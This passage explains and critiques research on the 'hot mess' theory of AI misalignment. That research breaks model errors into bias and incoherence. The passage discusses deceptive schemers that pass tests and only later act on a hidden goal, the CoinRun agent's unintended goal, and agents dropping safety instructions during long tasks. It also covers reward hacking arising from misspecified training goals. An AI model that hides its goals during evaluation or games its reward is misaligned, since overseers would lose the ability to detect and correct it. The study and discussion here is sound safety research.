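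Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If that holds generally, most failures of a powerful but imperfect model would come from inconsistency rather than from coherent pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether coherence gets harder to learn as the dimension grows. It varied the number of parameters, but the state space always had four dimensions.

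Variance also means something different here. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point led to the same path every time, and all the variance came from differences between starting points. Suppose the goal is 0 and a model always stops after covering three quarters of the distance. From −4 and 4 it ends at −1 and 1, which average to 0, so its bias is zero and its incoherence is 100%, even though it makes the same kind of mistake each time.

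The critical post objects that the small transformers were biased because they lacked ability, not because they tended to pursue something else. Wrong answers to benchmark questions can have the same cause. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception, not an unintended goal.

### Can a model fail inconsistently and still have a stable goal?

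The measure requires tasks with known correct answers, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, because calculating bias requires a correct answer. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But that bias would appear only once the schemer acted on its goal. A schemer that gave the right answers in tests would leave no systematic error to measure, and its occasional unintentional mistakes could make it look incoherent.

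Errors on hard questions are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a stable goal. A person who makes random slips in a difficult calculation can still have firm plans for the next ten years. Varied behaviour can even be the best way to pursue a goal, since some games, as one commenter notes, require players to randomise. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each option at random a third of the time, so its moves vary while its goal stays the same.

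The CoinRun agent, which learned to go right, is also direct evidence that networks can learn a coherent unintended goal. One commenter uses this agent to defend the study's approach, arguing that if training produced strong general abilities but left the goal loosely determined, we would expect consistent failures like the agent's. Inconsistent failures in language models would then be some evidence against that picture. The same commenter thinks the evidence is extremely weak for much more capable AI.

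Advanced systems could do serious harm even if they turn out to be incoherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* gives the example of the US Congress, which was among the least coherent organisations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would acquire resources and influence effectively despite its internal conflicts. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would then be five times as effective.

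Less dramatic failures could also be dangerous, because an agent can cause an accident without having a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes agents that lose track of a safety instruction during a long task and others that fail to look for a danger they could have discovered. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the measured incoherence. It suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides, but does not report such a test.

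Hägele and colleagues do not claim that incoherence would protect people from badly chosen training goals. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = distance from the training objective + distance between the training objective and the intended one.

The researchers believe that the second part of the bias was negligible in their tasks, which had clear targets. But they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, it would come to account for most of the error, because greater capability reduces only the first part and the variance. Suppose the two parts of the bias are 3 and 1, and the variance is 16. The total error is then (3 + 1)² + 16 = 32, and the incoherence is 50%. If better training divides the first part and the variance by 100, the error falls to about 1.2 and the incoherence to 13%. The error is now much smaller, but most of it comes from the model consistently pursuing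 what the developers mistakenly rewarded. The researchers therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and misspecified goals.
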